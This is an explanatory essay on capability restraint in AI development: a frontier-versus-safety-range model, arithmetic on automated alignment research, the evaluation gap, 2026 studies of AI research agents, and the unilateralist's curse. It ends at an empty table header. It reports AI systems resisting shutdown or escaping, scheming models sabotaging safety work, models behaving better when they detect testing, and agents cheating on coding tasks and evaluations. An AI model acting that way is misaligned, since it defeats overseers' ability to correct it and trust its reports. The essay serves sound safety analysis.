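# Capability restraint: how norms and laws could stop the least cautious AI developers from outrunning safety work

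## What capability restraint means

Capability restraint is the ability to slow, steer or halt the development and deployment of more powerful AI systems when continuing would be unsafe. For example, a company might postpone a training run until its safety tests are ready, or a government might forbid the run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the idea under this name in March 2025, in a series of essays on how people might build very powerful AI and stay in charge of it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which builds such systems, but writes about restraint in a personal capacity.

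### Alignment and loss of control

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their engineers use thousands of specialised chips to train a large neural network on huge amounts of text and other data, and later on practice tasks. During training, a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its performance. Staff then test the system, use it inside the company and sell access to it. Developers shape the system's behaviour through data and feedback rather than writing it line by line, and then examine the result.

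Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes the difficulty as a tension between safety, meaning avoiding a loss of control, and access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Such AI would be far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. People hope it would cure diseases and speed up science, but pursuing those benefits can lead to a loss of control.

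He defines loss of control in terms of AI systems that have "gone rogue", meaning that they seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. They might, for instance, resist shutdown, misrepresent their own abilities, tamper with their training or escape from the computers they run on. Control is lost if this happens on a large enough scale, and people fail to correct it, so that rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. Many systems with different aims could cause this without a common plan. Voluntarily handing power to AI does not count as loss of control, though it would make later rogue behaviour more effective. The worry arises because power helps with almost any goal. A capable AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself over many steps, could therefore have a reason to seek power whatever its goal.

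Making a superintelligent system safe may take a great deal of research, and human researchers are few and slow, so some developers want AI systems to do the research. Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that OpenAI's former "superalignment" team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. He argues that if safety work still depended on people, they would probably run out of time. AI labour could speed up work on capabilities (making systems more powerful), and each stronger system could then speed up the next round.

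### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model of safe AI development, starting with a single developer. Each AI system falls on a scale from weak to powerful, depending on both what it can do and what its operators allow it to do. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it can build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range at every step.

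Suppose a developer's best system has a capability level of 60, and the developer's safety range ends at 70. A planned training run would produce a system at 85. The developer can first do the safety work needed to extend the range to 85, or it can shrink or postpone the run. If its tests wrongly place the end of the range at 90, it will go ahead with the run as planned and exceed its safety range without knowing.

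Whether AI development stays safe depends on safety progress, risk evaluation, and capability restraint. Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, or makes it easier to stay within that range. It includes research on shaping an AI system's motives, limits on what the system can reach from its operating environment, and work to harden the outside world against attacks by rogue systems. Risk evaluation locates the capability frontier and the safe range, and forecasts where the next step in development will put them. Developers can do this with tests for dangerous abilities, extrapolations from earlier systems, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Capability restraint holds the frontier back, or turns development in another direction, for as long as the safe range falls short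 of it.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat lamp (safety progress) melts the slime, a weak flashlight (risk evaluation) shows where it is, and the explorers must be able to stand still (restraint) until the lamp has melted the slime ahead. A developer that could not stop would run into danger even if its tests detected it, and one with poor tests would not know when to stop.

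Complete restraint could in principle avoid the danger without any safety progress, because nobody would build superintelligent agents. Carlsmith would rather have both safety and the benefits, but he would accept giving up some of the benefits to keep people in control, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure".

The model doesn't specify where any developer's safety range ends today. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would put the limit very high, and anyone who considers AI development safe by default would set no limit and so see no need for restraint on this ground. Carlsmith addresses his case for restraint to people who accept that loss of control is a realistic possibility.

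He lists five kinds of restraint:

- caution on the part of a single developer;
- limits on what a developer has to work with, such as computing power, money or skilled staff;
- voluntary coordination, for example through mutual commitments that each side can check;
- enforcement of safety norms and practices, for example by governments;
- other social incentives, such as protests, boycotts, withdrawals of investment and public wariness of AI products.

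Forms of capability restraint differ in how much they rely on the developer's view of the danger. Caution and voluntary coordination work mainly with developers who see some risk. A chip shortage or a law with penalties can slow a company whose managers see no risk.

### Bans, pauses and slower technology

A permanent ban on advanced AI is the extreme case of restraint, and most restraint would be more conditional. The two are easy to confuse. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, includes an objection that asks whether humanity should never build powerful AI and simply die when the sun consumes the Earth. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith puts particular weight on "building the brakes", which means having the option to hold back if stronger evidence of danger arrives. He also wants a way to approve the next step once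 it is safe, and room for the alignment research that the delay should make possible. He grants that a plain global halt might be worth having if the danger were extreme and anything subtler proved too complicated to run.

Carlsmith compares a good regime for capability restraint to a responsible scaling policy, a document in which a developer sets out the safeguards it needs before it moves to a higher level of capability. Safeguards would be checked again at each new level, and those who run the regime could change the standard as circumstances change, for instance if projects outside the regime are catching up. Public debate often focuses on "a pause", which Carlsmith thinks misleadingly suggests that developers would stop once, solve the problem and then resume the race as before.

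Restraint is also narrower than a slowdown of all technology, or even of all AI. Systems that are narrow, act less independently or have only short-term goals may deliver many of the same benefits with less risk that they try to seize power. Redirecting effort towards such systems counts as restraint, just as stopping does. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith expects this to sacrifice more than supporters of such proposals tend to hope, but he agrees that there are more options than going ahead or stopping.

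### Premature deployment

Limits on public release alone would miss much of the danger, because a developer can deploy a system prematurely without releasing it. In the model, premature deployment means any use, inside or outside the company, of a system beyond the developer's safety range.

Internal use counts because a company may give a system more access than any customer would, for example to its code, computing clusters or security tools. Carlsmith observes that AI systems could sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they were already doing most of the security work. A system that helps to build its own successor could also influence how the successor turns out.

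Training matters too, although a system in training is not yet in use. Carlsmith orders loss-of-control scenarios by how much power people have already given to AI. At one end, a system escapes from a high-security lab and takes over while its developer is only running safety tests and nobody is using it for anything else. Carlsmith gives no probability for this scenario, which is the hardest for the AI because it starts with almost nothing except its own abilities. If this scenario is possible at all, a rule that applies only at release would come too late, and restraint would have to cover the decision to train the system. This is why the capability frontier includes what a developer has built as well as what it has deployed.

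A developer might knowingly deploy a system too early for fear of falling behind, or it might do so because it mistakenly believes the system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the mistaken belief could arise when AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Much of this research consists of tasks that people find hard to supervise, so the agents could produce a compelling but badly misleading safety assessment even if none of them intended sabotage. The developer would then deploy a misaligned system, believing it was safe. The paper makes an argument about a plan to automate alignment research and does not report an actual case of this happening.

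### What the model leaves out

Carlsmith calls this a toy model, and its most obvious simplification is its single scale of capability. Real systems are strong at some things and weak at others. A system that is brilliant at mathematics might pose little danger, while one that is mediocre overall might be dangerous because it excels at breaking into computers. Carlsmith replies that the model extends naturally to many dimensions, where the task is to stay out of unsafe regions. A developer could then avoid danger by changing which capabilities it builds, as well as by stopping.

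The sharp line between safe and unsafe is also artificial, because safety comes in degrees. Someone has to choose an acceptable probability of failure to decide where the safety range ends. Two developers with identical evidence could disagree about whether a deployment is premature because one tolerates a risk of one in a hundred and the other only one in a thousand, and better testing would not settle that disagreement.

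Carlsmith names other limitations of the model. It doesn't clearly distinguish developing a system from deploying it, treats loss of control as a single threshold even though failures vary in severity, and leaves out how one developer's risks can interact with another's. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a developer who can build a system safely may still choose a careless method. The model leaves out the downsides of delay too, though Carlsmith's 2026 essay discusses them at length.

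### The developers who worry least

When several developers are building AI, each has its own frontier and safety range, and one careful company cannot keep the others within their safety ranges. A reader made this point in a comment on Carlsmith's April 2025 essay on automating alignment research. The reader argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and that no effort spent on automating alignment could remove this possibility. Because there is no established way to estimate or address the risk, the reader wrote, people will judge it differently, and those with the lowest estimate of the risk or the least concern about it will inevitably push capabilities forward as fast as they can.

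The reader seemed to see only one societal remedy, which was to have norms or laws against outrunning safety work. These would slow capabilities research through social pressure, politically legitimate force or both. Norms are shared expectations about conduct that people uphold through reputation and social pressure, while the state enforces laws.

Carlsmith basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, and he was very worried about the least cautious actors pushing forward prematurely. He also thought restraint would remain important even if alignment research were successfully automated. He expected norms and laws to play an important role but, unlike the reader, did not call them the only remedy. His five kinds of restraint include an individual company's caution and a lack of computing power, neither of which requires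 a norm or a law.

A comment thread also can't provide enough support for the word "inevitable." The prediction would fail if the least worried developers lacked the means to continue alone, or if they changed their minds. Two months earlier, Carlsmith had written that most actors have reason to avoid losing control of their own systems, so even a very incautious developer might become more careful if it had better information about the risk or if others shared safety techniques with it.

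## Why automated alignment research does not remove the need for restraint

It isn't obvious why restraint would still matter once AI systems can do alignment research, as Carlsmith believes it would. If a company could put thousands of AI researchers to work on safety, its safety range might grow as fast as its capability frontier, and then nobody would have to wait. The case that waiting would still be necessary has four premises:

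- Making a more powerful system safe takes a lot of work, and the work takes time.
- AI labour speeds up capabilities research as well as alignment research.
- Capabilities research may be easier to automate, because people can check its results more easily.
- A failure of alignment in a powerful system may be irreversible, while a developer can repeat a failed capabilities experiment.

If all four premises are true, a developer may be able to build a dangerous system before finishing the work that would make it safe, and going ahead could be an irreversible mistake. The argument can hold without the premise that capabilities research is easier to automate. Simple arithmetic shows that safety work could still take longer even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally.

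### Sixty months of safety work

Suppose a developer could reach its next capability level in three months, but the safety work for that level would take human researchers 60 months. (These numbers are invented.) With human labour alone, the developer would have to hold back for 57 months. If AI systems sped up alignment research tenfold, the safety work would take six months, and the developer would still have to hold back for three. Avoiding any delay would require at least a twentyfold speed-up.

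The restraint needed is the amount of work divided by the speed-up, minus the time until the new level arrives. This depends heavily on the amount of work, which nobody knows in advance. Using AI researchers may add to that work, because someone has to test their reliability and check their output. If this adds 30 months of work, the tenfold speed-up still leaves a need for six months of restraint, and eliminating that need takes a thirtyfold speed-up.

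The answer changes more sharply if AI can't speed up some of the work at all. Some experiments have to run for weeks, and people may insist on reading the evidence before they approve a system. If six of the 60 months can't be shortened, a tenfold speed-up cuts the other 54 to 5.4, for a total of 11.4 months. Faster AI researchers could shorten only the 5.4 months, so the developer would always have to hold back for at least three months.

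| Assumption | Safety work at a tenfold speed-up | Restraint needed | Speed-up that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months of work, all of which AI can speed up | 6 months | 3 months | 20-fold |
| 30 months of extra work | 9 months | 6 months | 30-fold |
| AI cannot speed up 2 of the 60 months | 7.8 months | 4.8 months | 58-fold |
| AI cannot speed up 6 of the 60 months | 11.4 months | 8.4 months | None |
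| Only 20 months of work | 2 months | None | About 7-fold |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a current example, in which human code review became the constraint as Anthropic's AI system Claude produced more of the company's code.

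The example also shows how much automation helps. Suppose the new capability level would have taken 30 months with human labour, and AI speeds up both kinds of research tenfold. The necessary restraint then falls from 30 months to three, which is far easier to ask of a company or a government. Carlsmith values automated alignment research largely for this reason, since he doubts the world could manage a very long halt. But the next level would also arrive sooner. If every level had the same proportions, the developer would still spend half its time waiting, in shorter, more frequent stops.

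Carlsmith writes that automated alignment research could fail even if AI systems are capable of doing it, because it gets too little computing power, money, staff or leadership attention. Chips that run automated safety researchers can't train the next model at the same time, so a developer may have to give up some capabilities progress just to get the tenfold speed-up.

### How much AI speeds up capabilities research

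The three months in the example depend on how fast capabilities research goes, and therefore on the loop in which each stronger AI system speeds up work on the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop would have to be to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

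The rough estimate starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Improvements get harder to find, so on these figures research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at a steady rate.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% per point.

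For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude sped up their work fourfold. Claude had gained 16 points on the index in a little over a year, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. That is well below 15%, which would have compounded to about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' estimate was probably too high.

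This is only partly reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research, and they expect the return per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Capabilities research can also outrun safety work without passing the threshold, because a gain of 9% per point still speeds it up and developers keep adding chips and staff.

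Bottlenecks could slow the loop. Better algorithms may only help if there is more computing power to train on, and experiments need chips too. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. These bottlenecks would lengthen the three months in the example and reduce the restraint needed.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reaches a more alarming conclusion from a simpler model, in which capability grows in proportion to its current level and therefore exponentially. But the model assumes that automated research overcomes shortages of data and hardware and diminishing returns to ideas. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, steady exponential growth with fixed inputs is the borderline between progress that fizzles out and progress that accelerates, and their rough estimate falls on the fizzling-out side.

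Neither model includes a separate rate of progress for alignment research. But the economists expect any acceleration to come first in work that is easy to verify, such as software and mathematics. Whether alignment research would also accelerate depends on how much of it is easy to verify.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how well people can judge capabilities research and how well they can judge alignment research. Developers can score a model's capabilities by its benchmark results, its revenue or how much working code it produces. Good measures like these help developers automate a task, because they can train AI systems directly on the scores and see which changes to their methods helped.

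Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, a single measurement, such as how well a model predicts text, settles most questions. Evaluation is less clear-cut in ordinary empirical science, where researchers have to interpret results and choose the next experiment, but they can test an interpretation by checking its predictions. With conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often still disagree.

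Alignment researchers can count how often a model lies in a test. They can also run experiments on what goes on inside a model or on how its behaviour carries over to new situations, which Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research. He worries most about automating conceptual alignment research, whose results can't be tested before people have to rely on them. This includes working out how a future system might seize power, criticising safety plans that nobody can test yet, and making the overall argument that a system is safe. Some of this work may stop being conceptual in his sense as AI systems improve and its results become testable.

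Bowkis and colleagues think the difficulty extends further into empirical work. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers instead use honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, or weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Even a routine safety test requires smaller judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a borderline response.

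Combining the results is also hard. Suppose that ten AI-written papers each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing aims of its own. Together they would be strong evidence if they were independent. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of one model share their training and blind spots. Training on human approval also tends to remove only the errors that people notice.

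Lermen adds that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos Preview during testing, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised it was being tested, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen argues that this is less of a problem for capabilities tests, because a model can't fake a high score on a problem it can't solve.

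The volume of research would also make human checking harder. Lermen estimates that in a day, 10,000 automated researchers could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while 1,000 people reading full-time could read about 100 million words. People would not need to read everything, and AI systems could summarise the output, but people would then depend on those summaries being accurate.

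### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith accepts that the gap exists but thinks people often exaggerate it. He argues first that poor evaluation slows capabilities research too. AI systems already cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, for example by getting round the tests instead of solving the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time. A company could also lose months to an AI-written research plan that merely matched its managers' assumptions. Developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, and so do firms that want AI to find medicines or design products. Much of what they learn should carry over to alignment.

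Carlsmith himself finds this only partly reassuring, because the stakes are often lower in other sciences and the help might come too late. If developers automate capabilities research well before the other sciences, they may use up most of the available time before better ways of evaluating fuzzy work exist.

Carlsmith also argues that automated empirical research can help automate conceptual research. AI researchers could try out many ways for AI to help people check difficult work, such as splitting a problem into smaller parts or having two systems argue opposing sides. They could study how well training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and develop tools that show whether a model is trying to mislead its users. People would then have better grounds for trusting AI on questions they can't settle by experiment. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that does alignment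 research as well as the best human experts won't require any major conceptual advance that nobody can test.

For this plan to succeed, methods that work on tasks where people know the right answer must also work on tasks where they don't. Bowkis and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem, because developers can't directly measure how well a method carries over to a task whose results they can't judge. They also think that schemes for splitting up a problem lack a good way to recombine pieces of evidence that share a hidden error. Carlsmith's plan seems a sensible way to address the evaluation gap, but he hasn't shown that it would close the gap quickly enough to keep up with capabilities.

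Carlsmith also notes that a scheming AI system might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best work. He finds it plausible that the first AI systems able to do expert-level alignment research won't be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If developers were relying on schemers, he thinks they should first look for another plan, such as restraint.

### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

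The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, teams of five AI agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. It could then see what the other agents had tried and start again, for up to 48 hours.

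The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each person was paid $150 an hour.

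These figures do not establish a speed-up for alignment research. Each person wrote down an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. With that many noisy scores, the highest is probably due partly to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison and that frontier-lab researchers with more time might have produced stronger ideas.

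In a separate trial that came closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

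These results count against Lermen's broad claim that alignment research mostly lacks usable metrics. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. An unknown failure has no benchmark to improve on. Other failures might appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, which would make each test slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

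Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference paper.

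The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws along the way, and the agents mostly added caveats in response. A repeat run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same problems.

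Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The contrast with the alignment study is still informative because the main runs in both studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did well when it could use a score to check whether a method worked, but badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

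So the important difference may be between measurable and open-ended research, and both alignment and capabilities research include some of each. Capabilities research also needs judgement about which ideas to pursue, and if AI remains poor at this, progress in capabilities will slow as well. Alignment is at a disadvantage only to the extent that more of its essential work is open-ended. Bowkis, Lermen and their colleagues give reasons to think that it is, but neither experiment measured this. A proper comparison would give the same AI agents similarly important tasks from both fields and measure how much they sped up each field compared with people working alone.

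### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Developers may not get a second attempt at a safety assessment for a very powerful AI system, because the system could take control before anyone found the error. Speed matters less when developers can correct their mistakes later, as scientists usually can. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to drop the idea, and the years of mistaken belief did no lasting damage.

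Today a developer that finds a problem can return to an earlier model, retrain the new one or stop using it. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system might hide its intentions and resist all three. By contrast, when a capabilities experiment fails, the developer has usually just spent money on computing power and got a disappointing model, and can try again.

The contrast is weaker for present systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to spot, because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. Developers can therefore learn a lot by trial and error while systems are still weak enough to correct, and Carlsmith's plan for automated empirical research depends on that learning. Nobody knows how capable systems can become before trial and error stops being safe. Carlsmith thinks, for instance, that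 researchers could contain a superintelligent system more easily if they only examined its internal workings and gave it no tasks.

Capabilities experiments can also be harmful. An experiment is dangerous when it succeeds and produces a system more powerful than its developer can control, because that success is itself an alignment failure.

If a mistake could be irreversible, a developer needs better evidence before it goes ahead, and better evidence usually takes more work. In the worked example, the risk of an irreversible mistake would raise the 60-month figure as well as the harm from getting the answer wrong. Automated research could supply more evidence, but much of it might share the same hidden error.

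### The case that little restraint is needed

The main counterargument is that there may be little safety work to do, that it may go quickly, or both. Carlsmith acknowledges that the alignment problem could be easy enough for a few human researchers to solve in a short time. In the example, restraint would be unnecessary if the work were 20 months and sped up only sevenfold, or if it were the original 60 months and sped up twentyfold.

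Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues found useful methods within hours and at low cost. Giving them experienced researchers' ideas to start from made no difference, which suggests that human ideas may not be the bottleneck on such tasks. Developers can run many such agents at once. Companies also want models that follow instructions and don't deceive their customers, which gives them a commercial reason to fund at least part of this work. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that capabilities research hasn't yet entered a self-sustaining acceleration.

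The case for relying on automated alignment research currently assumes that results on measurable failures will extend to the failures that are hardest to measure. It would be much stronger if automated researchers did equally well on failures that nobody had already defined, or if experts could show that the remaining conceptual questions don't matter for safety. Carlsmith considers it unwise to count on alignment being easy. Even if automation succeeds, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through a large amount of alignment research while AI is progressing very rapidly.

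Supporters of restraint can't show that a long delay will be necessary either. Nobody has measured how much safety work remains or how far AI can speed it up, and the delay needed in the example ranges from none to more than eight months under assumptions that are all easy to imagine. This uncertainty is a reason to build the ways to slow AI development that Carlsmith asks for, instead of fixing the length of a pause in advance.

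## How the least cautious developer comes to decide for everyone

Nobody knows how much safety work remains, so developers with the same evidence can disagree about whether the next system is safe to build. If any one of them can build it alone, the most optimistic developer will do so once it judges the system safe, even if the others doubt it is.

This selection effect would remain even if every developer wanted only what was best for the world and none cared about being first. Rivalry adds to the danger, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* of a race to the bottom on safety practices.

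### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

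In their model, each of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want to serve the common good, and the step has the same value whoever takes it. Nobody knows that value, so each actor makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

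Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be beneficial. One actor avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p, and n independent actors all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the step and taking it, the chance that at least one takes it is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. The chance rises with the number of developers even if none of them becomes more reckless.

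Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the errors. If the step has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 50%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of actors grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the step's harm exceeds it.

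Here the highest estimate decides, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows. A large group's average estimate can still be very accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The problem reverses when a step needs everyone's consent, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, because the most pessimistic member can then block something worthwhile.

### When developers make the same mistake

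AI developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since developers read much of the same research and use similar tests. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a note to the earlier, 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that real actors probably have overlapping information, which would require a far more complex model.

As a rough illustration, suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful step. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If they all share one judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise, the chance falls to 25%. If they always share one judgement, it is 10%, the same as for a single developer.

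| How often the five share one judgement | Harmful step if anyone can act alone | Harmful step if a majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

When developers all make the same errors, the number of developers matters less, but voting also becomes much less useful, because five developers who have made the same mistake will vote for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI-written papers could all assume the same mistaken theory, and companies could share a mistake in the same way. If every developer relies on the same flawed safety test, improving the test will do more good than reducing the number of developers.

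### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. The simplest way to follow it is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. That can remove disagreements that come from missing information, but some disagreements persist after everyone has heard the same facts, and some information is too dangerous to share.

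An actor can also correct its own estimate by asking what it should believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the likelihood that the winner has overestimated the prize. In one worked example, a single actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 standard deviations with two actors and to 1 with four. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is therefore not a flaw that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that rational actors could avoid it without even communicating, but they doubt that people can usually do the calculation, which typically requires at least a guess at how many others could take the same step.

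The remaining option is for actors to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else, such as a legislature or a majority of the group. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could agree on safety guidelines.

For AI, it is hard to say who should vote. A vote among the companies able to build a dangerous system would leave out anyone who had thought the project too dangerous to start, and nearly everyone the system would affect. Bostrom and colleagues discuss both problems without settling them. They also point out that national laws can recreate the curse between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

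Bostrom and colleagues concede that history complicates their principle, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had conformed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Their answer is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them.

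The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity, especially in science, but weaker when a step could end in an irreversible loss of control. We can't use past experience to estimate how often such gambles succeed, since a single failure might have left nobody able to learn from it.

### Why a developer may be incautious

In the model, every actor cares equally about the common good and measures the risk equally well. Real developers differ in both respects. The remedy depends on why a developer is the least cautious. It may think the risk is low, care little about the risk, or be unable to measure it properly.

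A developer that thinks the risk is low may change its mind in response to evidence, so the natural remedies are shared test results and open argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises the leaders of the French company Mistral for consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismissing them. Mistral's leaders could turn out to be right, and then the same exchange of evidence should make the other developers less worried. If the disagreement persists, a binding rule can still restrain the less worried developer.

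Evidence of risk does little to restrain a developer that doesn't care about harm to others. In an invented example, a training run would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, of which the company would bear $100 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's share is only $1 billion, so the run is profitable for the company even if everyone agrees on the 1%. A ban would change the decision, and so would a large enough penalty for skipping safeguards. A penalty that applied only after a catastrophe would come too late, and the company might be unable to pay it. As Carlsmith notes, though, most developers have selfish reasons to avoid losing control of their own systems, so complete indifference may be rare.

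A developer may care a great deal about safety and still go wrong if it can't measure risk well. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, doubling the standard deviation of the actors' errors from 1 to 2 raises the chance that at least one of five actors takes the harmful step from 58% to 84%. Better tests and outside evaluators would help, as would an approval gate, a rule that development may continue only after someone has accepted the evidence that the next step is safe. Penalties could encourage a developer to use the best tests available, but they can't supply tests that don't yet exist.

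It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's managers see little risk or don't care about it. The Future of Life Institute found large gaps in the tests for dangerous capabilities at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Either attitude might explain the gaps. A regulator that didn't know the reason would do better to require the tests than to rely on persuasion.

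### How independent experts rate developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Experts graded only the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

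The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). The "existential safety" column covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Developer | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
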